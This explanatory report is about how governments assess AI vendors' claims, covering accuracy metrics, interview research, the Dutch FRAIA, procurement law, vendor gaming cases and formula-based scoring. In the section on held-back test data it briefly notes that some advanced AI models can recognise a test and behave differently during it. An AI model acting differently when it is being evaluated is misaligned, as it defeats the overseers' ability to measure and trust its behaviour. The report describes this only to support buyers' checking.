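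The assessor points out that 360 out of 500 is 72%. The engineer explains that the company left out the 100 questions the chatbot declined to answer, and 360 of the remaining 400 is 90%. The assessor asks to see the 40 wrong answers, and the engineer opens the log. Fifteen of the answers give the wrong fee or deadline.

The assessor asks the engineer, "What result would make you stop using the 90% figure?" The engineer says that anything below 80% with a new customer would be a problem. When the assessor asks whether that has happened, the engineer says it has, once, in a city with out-of-date permit pages. In a separate call, the assessor asks the salesperson what the 90% means, and the salesperson says that nine out of ten residents get the right answer.

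The engineer's figure is defensible, but the salesperson's description of it is wrong. In the company's own test, only 72% of questions got a correct answer. The city now knows that it needs staff to handle the questions the chatbot declines, that errors about fees and deadlines need separate attention, and that it should update its permit pages before launch. It would have learned none of this from a checklist item worth five points for "accuracy of at least 90%", although a well-designed form could have included fields for the number of questions, the number declined and the number correct.

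Kuehnert and colleagues judged vendors' performance claims by whether the evaluation had both a dataset and a metric. The first few questions in the exchange established both. The dataset was 500 questions written by staff, and the metric was correct answers as a share of the questions answered. If another vendor counted declined questions as errors, its score of 85% would be better than this vendor's 90%.

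The live run needs enough cases to be informative. Suppose the chatbot answers every question in the demonstration and gets 16 out of 20 right. That is below 90%, but a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer right on about 13% of such tests. If it gets 80 out of 100 right, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a 90% chatbot would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. These figures assume that the city draws the questions at random from those residents actually ask. A sales demonstration with five questions the vendor chose gives almost no evidence about the error rate, however impressive the answers are.

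### Evidence from job interviews

Psychologists have studied how well job interviews work. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers rate the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression. Researchers measure validity by the correlation between the interview rating and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

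In a 2022 review of decades of hiring studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. This means the ratings account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance, respectively (the square of each correlation). SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor, ahead of cognitive ability.

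The ranking depends partly on a statistical correction. Employers can observe the performance only of the people they hired, who vary less than the whole pool of applicants. This makes any selection method look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the 2022 review found flaws in how earlier reviews had made this adjustment, and that its revised estimates often differ a good deal from the old ones. Some psychologists dispute the new method, mainly because of what it implies for cognitive tests.

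In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) studied why people trust unstructured interviews despite their poor record. They asked students to predict other students' grades with or without an interview, and the interviews made the predictions worse. The researchers attribute this partly to dilution, in which irrelevant details from a conversation weaken the influence of useful information such as past grades. Another reason is sensemaking, the ability to find a coherent story in almost anything a person says.

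To test sensemaking, the researchers included interviews with random answers, which were worthless as evidence. People still formed confident impressions from them. In a third experiment, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none. Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews at all for screening decisions.

This research transfers to AI procurement only in part. A job interview lets the employer observe the person who will do the work, whereas a salesperson's charm and knowledge don't affect the product's error rate. In that respect, an unstructured chat with a vendor may be even less useful than one with a job candidate. But an interviewer who asks for a test log is collecting evidence from outside the conversation, which the students predicting grades were not doing. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary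 on Sackett's work, points out that an interview is only a method and can measure almost any skill or characteristic, depending on the questions. The figure of 0.42 therefore applies to the kinds of interviews in the hiring studies and does not predict how well an interview about bias tests would work.

The warning about confidence probably transfers best, because it concerns the interviewer. An official who leaves a meeting feeling sure about a vendor should not treat that feeling as evidence. If the city has already run its own test, the panel can record what the results mean before it meets the sales team, so that a pleasant meeting does not lead it to give them less weight.

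A structured process can also allow follow-up questions. A panel can ask every bidder about the same claims and follow the same six steps each time, though the details will differ. It can then rate the evidence for each claim on a written scale, as Kuehnert and colleagues did with the FactSheets.

### A Dutch assessment built for discussion

The Netherlands has an official Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), which consists of open questions and produces no overall score. Utrecht University developed it in 2021 for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. The ministry's *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) describes it as a "discussion and decision-making tool" for government bodies that are building, buying or using an algorithm. As with Canada's form, the public body assesses its own project, but the Dutch version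 requires a group to discuss it.

The government released a shorter second version of the IAMA in February 2026. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), it also fits Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires an assessment of how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights. In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) recommend that four to seven people meet in person with a moderator. The group must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. They suggest two sessions of two hours, a break for the lawyer to do research, and a final hour to reach a conclusion.

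The group first discusses the problem the algorithm is meant to solve, then the data and the model, how staff will use the output, and which rights the system could affect. Many questions require a judgement and the reasons for it, such as when the quality is good enough and which measurements would show that. Gerards and colleagues warn that when generative AI is bought from an outside supplier, it is usually impossible to find out what data it was trained on or what biases it has. Vendors described the same gap in the FactSheet study.

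The assessment does contain one rating. The group rates the harm to a right as light, medium or serious, based on how important the right is and how far the algorithm would restrict it. A limited restriction of a less important aspect of a right is light, and a far-reaching restriction close to the core of a right is serious. Mixed cases are often medium. In the Dutch assessment, this rating determines how strong the justification has to be, whereas in Canada it would add points to a total. Serious harm is justified only if the algorithm is very effective and there is no real alternative, while a small improvement may be enough to justify light harm.

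If the AI Act prohibits the system, the organisation may not use it, and if the group decides that using the algorithm would not be reasonable given the harm, it has to start over. At the end, the group lists the interests on each side and writes advice on whether to go ahead and under what conditions. Gerards and colleagues accept that this weighing can never be entirely rational, because there is no objective way to compare cost savings with privacy. The responsible official or politician makes the decision and explicitly accepts or rejects any remaining risks.

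### How the Dutch assessment works in practice

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots, most of them in municipalities and other Dutch government bodies. Initially sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised. Participants were also interested to hear how people in other roles had made certain decisions while developing the algorithm. Several groups invited the company that had built their algorithm. The companies' developers were especially helpful on technical questions, but some complained about the time involved, which they would have to charge to the client.

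The pilots also had problems. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. Small groups sometimes had nobody who could ask a critical question, and in large ones a few people did most of the talking. The standard five hours was enough for many cases but often left no time to examine data quality or performance in depth. Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question well enough, and Straatman and colleagues saw a risk that people would treat the assessment as a box to tick. They write that "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates", so a favourable conclusion does not certify that the algorithm is acceptable. The positive reactions deserve some caution because the organisations had volunteered and the university that designed the tool helped to run and write up the pilots.

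In a later evaluation, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, graded 570 answers in ten completed assessments, all on the first version of the form. They checked whether each answer covered what the question asked, not whether it was true. Four assessments were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

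| Part of the Dutch assessment | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| Why use an algorithm | 27% |
| Data and algorithm | 39% |
| Use and oversight | 18% |
| Fundamental rights | 35% |

Some answers missed the point of the question. When asked about data quality, organisations would say who had checked the data but not what the check had found. Several replied "very open" when asked how open they could be about how the algorithm worked. Respondents understood "bias" differently, so they answered questions about it with comments on data quality, lists of the model's variables, or discussions of discrimination. In three of the ten assessments, the evaluators could not tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve.

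As in the FactSheet results, the answers were good on how people would use the system and poor on data. But these officials were not selling anything, so marketing cannot be the whole explanation. Many seem not to have known the answer or what a good answer looks like. The six privacy assessments that the same organisations supplied were all reasonable or excellent. Officials told Blijden and colleagues that privacy regulators publish guidance on what to write, but that there is little for human rights more broadly, and most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer. If that explains the difference, sample answers and access to a specialist would improve the answers more than rewording the questions would.

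Blijden and colleagues also found that a useful meeting could still produce a poorly completed form. All five organisations said the assessment had started ethical discussions that they had previously had much less often or not at all. Participants left some of what they learned in the meetings off the form. The discussions are encouraging for the organisation but don't much help an outsider, who has only the form to read. The study covered ten assessments from organisations that agreed to take part, so it cannot show how common these results are, and its evidence that the discussions were valuable comes from participants' own accounts.

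A buyer could improve on this by assigning someone to record the answers, the evidence and any disagreements during the meeting. The discussion also went less well on fundamental rights than on other subjects, because participants tended to argue from their own or their organisation's position. Someone representing the people affected by the system could have challenged that, but the organisations were still working out how to involve them.

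### What procurement rules allow

Public buyers can question bidders in person, but they have to plan for it before the tender starts. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has long let agencies use oral presentations to replace or supplement written information. The agency must keep a record of what it relied on, and both sides must put in writing anything they want in the contract.

American agencies also need to distinguish between asking a bidder to explain a test result and letting it improve its offer. Under the traditional rules, letting a bidder improve its offer counts as holding discussions, and an agency that does so with one shortlisted bidder must do so with all of them. The rewrite of the regulation relaxes that requirement.

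The EU's 2014 procurement directive offers a procedure called competitive dialogue for purchases that do not suit an ordinary tender, for example because the buyer cannot specify precisely enough what it needs or would have to adapt existing products. The buyer publishes its needs and award criteria, selects candidates and discusses any aspect of the purchase with each of them. It can drop some proposed solutions along the way, then closes the dialogue and asks for final tenders. It must treat the candidates equally and may not share one candidate's solution with another without permission. The procedure suits adversarial interviews fairly well because a vendor can explain its testing methods without revealing them to a competitor.

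Britain's Procurement Act 2023 gives buyers more freedom through its competitive flexible procedure. Buyers design their own process, which can include interviews, demonstrations and negotiation over several rounds, as long as they keep it proportionate to the purchase and describe it in the tender documents. A city could use the first round for written answers, the second for interviews about two or three claims, and the third for a test on its own cases.

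The British procedure also helps with the problem in the American satellite-terminal case, where the buyer changed its mind about certification after bids were in. A British buyer can refine its award criteria before inviting final tenders if it said in advance that it might, and if the change would not have kept an eliminated supplier in the competition. For example, if interviews reveal that declined questions matter more than the headline accuracy figure, the buyer can adjust the criteria within those limits and let the remaining bidders respond.

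Buyers in all three systems can also talk to suppliers before a tender begins, as long as no supplier gains an unfair advantage. This is the easiest time to discover that "90% accuracy" can mean 72%, because the buyer can still write the definition it wants into the criteria.

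## How vendors game each method and how to check their answers

Some vendors will be less helpful than the engineer in the chatbot example, who opened the test log when asked, and a few will lie. A vendor can lie on a scored checklist just by entering a better number or ticking a box, but this leaves a specific statement on record that someone can later prove false. With open questions, a vendor can often mislead a buyer without saying anything untrue.

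### A false score on a defence checklist

American defence contractors must implement a list of cybersecurity controls and report a score to the Department of Defense. A contractor starts at 110 and loses points for each missing control, with bigger deductions for more important controls, down to a minimum of -203.

MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a cybersecurity consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually -142. The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

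In 2025 the company paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. It admitted these dates and that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021. An official could have found this out much earlier by asking for the plans.

The company did not admit that anyone knew the score of 104 was wrong in January 2021, and people misread long technical lists. Its silence after July 2022 is much harder to excuse. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act over a defence contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment gave a lower one.

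The consultant had done a back-check, a second, independent measurement of something already reported. It exposed the error clearly because both scores used the same list and point values. If the Department had asked contractors to describe their security in their own words, MORSECORP could have written a few optimistic paragraphs, and a prosecutor would have struggled to prove them false. The false score still stayed in the system for almost two and a half years.

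### Nearly identical audit reports

A buyer who doesn't trust a vendor's own score can ask for an outside report. Software companies often provide a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes the company's security controls and the results of testing them. Delve, a startup once valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain these reports.

In March 2026 the anonymous author DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the startup Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks. The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems.

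Of the 494 reports, 259 covered how the controls had worked over a period of months. All 259 contained the same explanation for why the auditor could not test certain controls: the client had no security incidents, made no significant changes to key staff and lost no customers. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

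Delve denies the allegations. It called the post "misleading", according to The American Bazaar, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In a video on 3 April, its founders described the posts as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then, the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory.

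The template defence is partly convincing, because companies with similar cloud systems will describe them in similar words. It is weaker for the test results, which the auditor is supposed to write after looking at the evidence. DeepDelver also compared drafts with finished reports that clients had published and found no change except the auditor's signature. UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university's news project, said in a summary of press coverage from 4 April that Delve was dropping substandard audit firms and offering free re-audits. One founder acknowledged that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is not an admission of fraud.

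A buyer with only one of these reports would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that some large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve's documents when they reviewed vendors. The copying became obvious only when someone compared hundreds of reports, so governments that share vendor documents could catch it with a simple text search. A buyer working alone can pick one surprising detail and check it elsewhere. For example, an April press release announcing a new head of engineering would contradict a statement that no key staff changed that spring.

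Buyers also have a selfish reason to check certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them.

### Deciding that the checklist does not apply

A company can legally avoid a bad score by deciding that its product falls outside the rules. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

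The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, weights it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law applies if a company gives a software ranking 40% of the weight, and the interview and work experience 30% each. If the company changes the weights to 35% for the ranking, 35% for the interview and 30% for experience, the ranking no longer counts for more than any other criterion. The company can then argue that it needs no audit, even though the same software has almost as much influence on who gets the job.

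Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell why. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. *Null Compliance* is named for this uncertainty.

Nearly all the audits that employers did post had impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group, so rates of 30% and 40% give a ratio of 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 often attract attention in American discrimination cases, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish. The employers also chose and paid their auditors, which is another reason for caution.

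In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had a formal workbook for these reviews but had not used it, and had not consulted the city's technology office.

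The 32 companies were also among the few that had posted anything. Employers that had posted nothing faced little risk unless someone complained, and the complaints system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

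The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It therefore plans to use some open-ended questioning to enforce a law that resembles a one-item checklist. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. That may change, because the enforcement agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

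Buyers can make this kind of escape harder if they define a product by what it does. "Any software that scores or ranks people" leaves less room for argument than a definition that depends on how much weight a manager gives the score. Buyers can also require evidence for an answer of "not applicable", just as they would for a yes.

### How vendors game open questions

In the FactSheet study, many vendors got past open questions with vague answers, and nobody followed up. Vendors have more ways to avoid a question in a live meeting, and DeepDelver describes several in an account of being a Delve customer. DeepDelver was angry with Delve, however, and Delve disputes the wider allegations.

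During a short sales demonstration, staff clicked quickly through most of the product and stopped wherever it looked easy or automated. DeepDelver learned only later that many "integrations" with other software were forms for uploading screenshots. The sales team kept mentioning well-known customers. When clients later asked difficult questions in writing, Delve allegedly pressed them to join a call, where the founders were charming and reassuring. If a client complained about an auditor or a feature, the company promised that a better one was coming soon, and it gave some clients donuts.

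DeepDelver advises putting questions in writing and refusing the call. An assessor can still use both written questions and interviews, though this advice seems to conflict with the case for interviews. The vendor answers in writing, and the assessor asks follow-up questions in person. The assessor then sends the vendor a summary of the answers given in person to confirm, because a call with no record gives the buyer little to rely on later.

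Vendors also control who attends. A company may send a spokesperson who has rehearsed the slides but never seen the error log, and offer access to only one satisfied customer. The buyer can ask for people by role, such as whoever ran the March accuracy test, and pick a customer at random from the vendor's full list. The vendor may have a good reason to refuse, such as a confidentiality agreement, but the panel should record the refusal.

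Vendors can also simply use up the time for questions. If a vendor spends 40 minutes of a one-hour meeting on its presentation, and each question takes five minutes, the panel can ask only four. A vendor can also avoid a question by promising to answer later, if the answer then arrives after the decision. To prevent this, the panel can read the slides beforehand and start the meeting with its questions. It can also state in the tender documents that it will count any answer still missing after a set date against the vendor.

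AI has made it easier to evade questions in writing. Delve advertises AI agents on AWS Marketplace that help fill out security questionnaires, although DeepDelver claims the product contained very little AI. A vendor using such a tool can produce a full page on bias testing in seconds, even if no one has done a bias test. The panel still has to read the page, so ten extra questions on a form now take the buyer longer to review than they take the vendor to answer.

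If every bidder submits a polished answer, buyers also can't use the answers to tell good bids from bad ones. A ban on AI-written bids would be hard to enforce, and it would exclude some accurate answers while still allowing false ones written by people. Buyers would do better to ask for things that good writing cannot supply, such as a result on their own cases, and to have a named employee of the bidder confirm in writing that each answer is true.

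### When a false answer pays

A simple model from the economics of crime helps in deciding how much checking is enough. Let G be what the vendor expects to gain from a false answer, p the chance that someone detects it, and F the penalty if they do. For a vendor that cares only about money, a false answer pays when G > p × F.

Suppose a contract would earn the vendor a profit of $200,000, and a false accuracy figure raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50%. The expected gain from lying is 20% of $200,000, or $40,000. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $100,000, the expected penalty is $10,000, so the vendor comes out $30,000 ahead on average by lying.

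| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does a $40,000 lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 25% | $200,000 | $50,000 | No |

A buyer can therefore check more, punish more, or do both. Disqualification alone may be a weak penalty, because a bidder that would have lost with an honest answer gives up only the time it spent on the bid.

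A contractor that put its chance of getting caught at 5% would treat the $4.6 million penalty in the MORSECORP case as an expected cost of $230,000. The contractor might well guess that its chance of getting caught is low. The case was only the ninth settlement under a cybersecurity fraud initiative that the government announced in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Nine settlements could mean that few contractors lie or that the government catches few of those who do.

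*Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Suppose an employer expects publishing an audit to cost $120,000, including the auditor's fee and the risk that a bad result leads to a discrimination lawsuit. Not publishing is cheaper unless the chance of the full fine is above 22%. An employer that knew how the city handled complaints would probably have estimated a much lower chance.

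The model covers false answers but not vague ones. If a buyer heavily penalizes a false accuracy figure but not a claim of "industry-leading accuracy", a cautious vendor will make the vague claim. Vague answers need a penalty too, such as the mark the panel would give if the vendor had reported the worst plausible result.

Heavy penalties can also frighten honest vendors, who may make mistakes on a long form. One solution is to punish the failure to correct an error more than the error itself. A contract could waive the penalty if the vendor reports a mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Under such a clause, MORSECORP could have replaced its score of 104 in August 2022 without a fine, although it would still have had to fix its security.

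### What each check catches

| Check | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on demand | Policies that nobody follows, tests that never happened | Forged or pre-written documents |
| Random sampling of items | Many false answers on one form | A single false answer |
| Unannounced questions | Rehearsed answers | A well-informed person who lies |
| Tests on held-back data | Inflated performance figures | A product that changes after the test |
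| Contract warranties | Precise promises the vendor doubts it can keep | Vague promises, or a vendor that cannot pay |
| Whistleblowers | Lies that employees know about | Mistakes that nobody inside has noticed |

**Documents on demand.** A document is better evidence when the vendor did not create it alone. DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied clients with ready-made board minutes and risk assessments, and that the author's company had a public security page listing a penetration test (a simulated attack) that never took place. A buyer could ask who carried out the test and call them, rather than request more paperwork, which would not necessarily have exposed this. Short deadlines also help, because a vendor can find a real test log in an hour but needs longer to invent a convincing one.

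**Random sampling.** An assessor who cannot verify a whole form can pick items at random and ask for full evidence on each. The table gives the chance of finding at least one false answer on a 40-item checklist, assuming the assessor recognises every false answer they check.

| Items checked | 1 false answer | 4 false answers | 10 false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 78% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 96% |
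| 20 | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Checking ten items is likely to catch a vendor that invented a quarter of its answers, but it misses a single lie three times out of four. The assessor should therefore always check the few items that could decide the award and sample the rest. The vendor can know that the assessor will sample, as long as it cannot predict which items. In the $40,000 example, an assessor who checks five items has a 12.5% chance of catching a vendor with one false answer, so a penalty above $320,000 would remove the profit from lying.

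**Unannounced questions.** These are difficult to use in a public tender because the buyer must treat bidders equally. The panel could publish a list of 40 possible questions, draw five at random on the day, and put the same five to every bidder. Bidders would have to prepare for all 40, which is close to knowing the product. The panel should hold all the interviews on the same day so that later bidders are less likely to hear the questions in advance.

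**Tests on held-back data.** Suppose a city has 300 old permit questions with agreed answers. It gives bidders 100 to practise on and keeps 200 back. If a chatbot gets 95% of the practice questions right but only 80% of the hidden ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the practice set, because luck could easily produce a four-point gap but would almost never produce a 15-point one.

The city should run the hidden questions itself and keep some for a second test after delivery, because if the chatbot runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can read the questions from the first test in its logs. The second test also catches a vendor that demonstrated an expensive model and installed a cheaper one. Some advanced AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it, so it is also useful to check a sample of real conversations after launch.

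**Contract warranties.** A warranty makes a vendor financially liable if its answer is false. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* that MORSECORP's payments depended partly on meeting the Department of Defense's security rules. That condition let the government treat the company's invoices as false claims, whereas breaking a voluntary promise might have cost the company nothing.

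An accuracy guarantee has to be worded exactly. If the vendor promised only that its chatbot would be "90% accurate", the city and the vendor would argue over whether declined questions count as errors. The vendor should instead promise correct answers to 80% of the city's hidden questions, with declined questions counted as errors, and refund 2% of the annual fee for each percentage point below that. If the chatbot scored 72%, the vendor would refund 16% of the fee.

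Negotiating the warranty is a useful test of a vendor's claims. If a vendor claims 90% in a meeting but will guarantee only 70%, the panel should ask why. Some lawyers cut every guarantee out of habit, so comparing bidders matters more than any one refusal.

Vendors may also face some legal risk for broad statements that never reach a contract. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies over the Grok chatbot (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The states allege that the companies assured users that Grok was safe and well safeguarded while it was generating sexualised images of children and non-consenting adults. These are consumer-protection cases, so even if the states win, a city that bought a disappointing product would still be better off with a warranty.

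**Whistleblowers.** The government learned about MORSECORP from a whistleblower, whom Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, normally 15% to 30%, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Our Successes*. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5%.

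The more people know about a vendor's lie, the more likely a whistleblower is to expose it. If 20 employees know that a score is false and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. Rounding up an accuracy figure may involve only two people, but inventing a whole testing programme takes many more. A city that spends its own money may not be able to offer a reward under the federal law, but it can still name a confidential contact for the vendor's staff in the contract and forbid the vendor to punish anyone who uses it.

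## Reaching a verdict: formula, judgement or both

After the interviews and checks, a panel may have a test result, a security report, two reference calls and several pages of notes on each bidder, and it has to turn them into one decision. It can put marks into a formula, or discuss the evidence and form an overall view. Either method works with checklist or interview answers.

Psychologists call verdicts reached by formula mechanical and those reached by judgement clinical, because early studies compared formulas with clinicians' predictions. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the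 doctors had recorded did predict survival, which shows that the doctors had noticed useful information but combined it poorly.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing formulas with expert judgement and found that formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and Meehl later reached much the same conclusion from 136 comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, also of 136 studies, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Formulas therefore usually have a modest advantage or none, but they cost much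 less.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance and experts' predictions at 0.28, accounting for about 19% and 8% of the variation. The experts knew the jobs, and many had more information about the candidates than the formula used. The formulas' advantage was smaller for promotions (0.42 against 0.36), and for two of the five outcomes it disappeared under the strictest statistical correction. In one sample of 38 students, faculty members predicted better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54).

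Dawes reports a study of bank loan officers that may be more relevant to vendors, because the officers were judging companies. They looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better than that.

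### Why formulas tend to win

Experts often give the same fact more weight in one case than in another. Suppose an official rates Bidder X at 5 for accuracy and 8 for support, and Bidder Y at 4 and 7. On Monday, when the official considers X, accuracy seems most important, so the official gives it 70% of the weight and X scores 5.9. On Thursday, after a pleasant call with Y's help desk, the official gives support 70% instead, and Y scores 6.1. Y wins, although X is better on both criteria and would win under any fixed weights.

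The research suggests that most of the variations in an expert's weights are errors, though some may have good reasons behind them. Researchers can estimate the average weights behind an expert's past judgements and apply them mechanically to the same cases. Kuncel and colleagues report that these models consistently outperform the experts they are based on. Any insight the experts have beyond the formula typically adds little or nothing to accuracy.

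Dawes found that a formula can work without well-chosen weights. The table compares judges with two kinds of formula, one that weights every item equally and one that uses weights fitted to past results and then tested on new cases. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, judged by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
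| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than the fitted weights three times out of four, although the committee's figure comes from only 23 students. If higher scores on every item go with better outcomes, changing the weights has little effect on the ranking. With two unrelated items, a score that doubles the first still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that doubles the second. Fitted weights can do worse than equal weights because they pick up accidental patterns in past cases. Dawes estimates that fitting becomes worthwhile once there are 15 to 20 past cases for each item.

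Equal weights work only if the items are on comparable scales, because an item on which bidders' scores barely differ has little effect on the ranking.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no item for broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone can see that the prediction is now wrong.

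But people often mistake irrelevant details for broken legs. Suppose a formula picks the better of two vendors in 70 of 100 purchases, and a panel reverses it in 20 of them for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant. On average, the formula would have been right in 14 of those 20 purchases and wrong in six, so the panel loses 14 correct choices, gains six, and ends up with 62 instead of 70. Overrides help only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the panel picks out. A broken leg easily meets that condition, but a vague worry about a vendor's attitude probably doesn't.

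### Do these results apply to AI vendors?

Both meta-analyses dealt mainly with predictions about people, and a city buying a chatbot has much less data than an admissions office. With five criteria, the city would need 75 to 100 past purchases with known results before it could expect fitted weights to beat equal ones, and it may have made only three. It therefore can't fit the weights, but it can still add up the marks. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that organisations with few cases take weights from published research or average the opinions of several experts.

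The city may not agree on what counts as success either. Two years after the purchase, the permit office might look at repeat calls, the IT department at outages and the mayor at complaints. Dawes describes how Denver handled a similar disagreement in 1974, when the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups said it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, got the policymakers to name what mattered: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted them equally.

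The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. Most of the benefit probably came from separating the policy questions from the technical ones. Only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the rest did worse than some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. The case shows that equal weights can settle an argument, but not that they predicted anything, because nobody compared the choice with later results on the street.

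AI products also change faster than jobs do. Kuncel and colleagues dismiss the worry that a formula will go out of date, partly because the main components of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades. That reason is weaker for software. For example, now that AI can write a polished answer, a formula that still awards points for one adds noise to the total. The buyer has to review the formula's items before each tender, which matters more than adjusting their weights.

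The biggest difference from medicine is that vendors can read the formula and adapt their bids to it, whereas publishing a scoring rule does not change a biopsy. This weakens the case for formulas, though less than it first appears, because misleading documents can also mislead a panel that forms an overall view. An experienced assessor may notice something odd in a document, and should then order a back-check and correct the mark. This uses human judgement to improve the evidence, while the formula still combines the marks.

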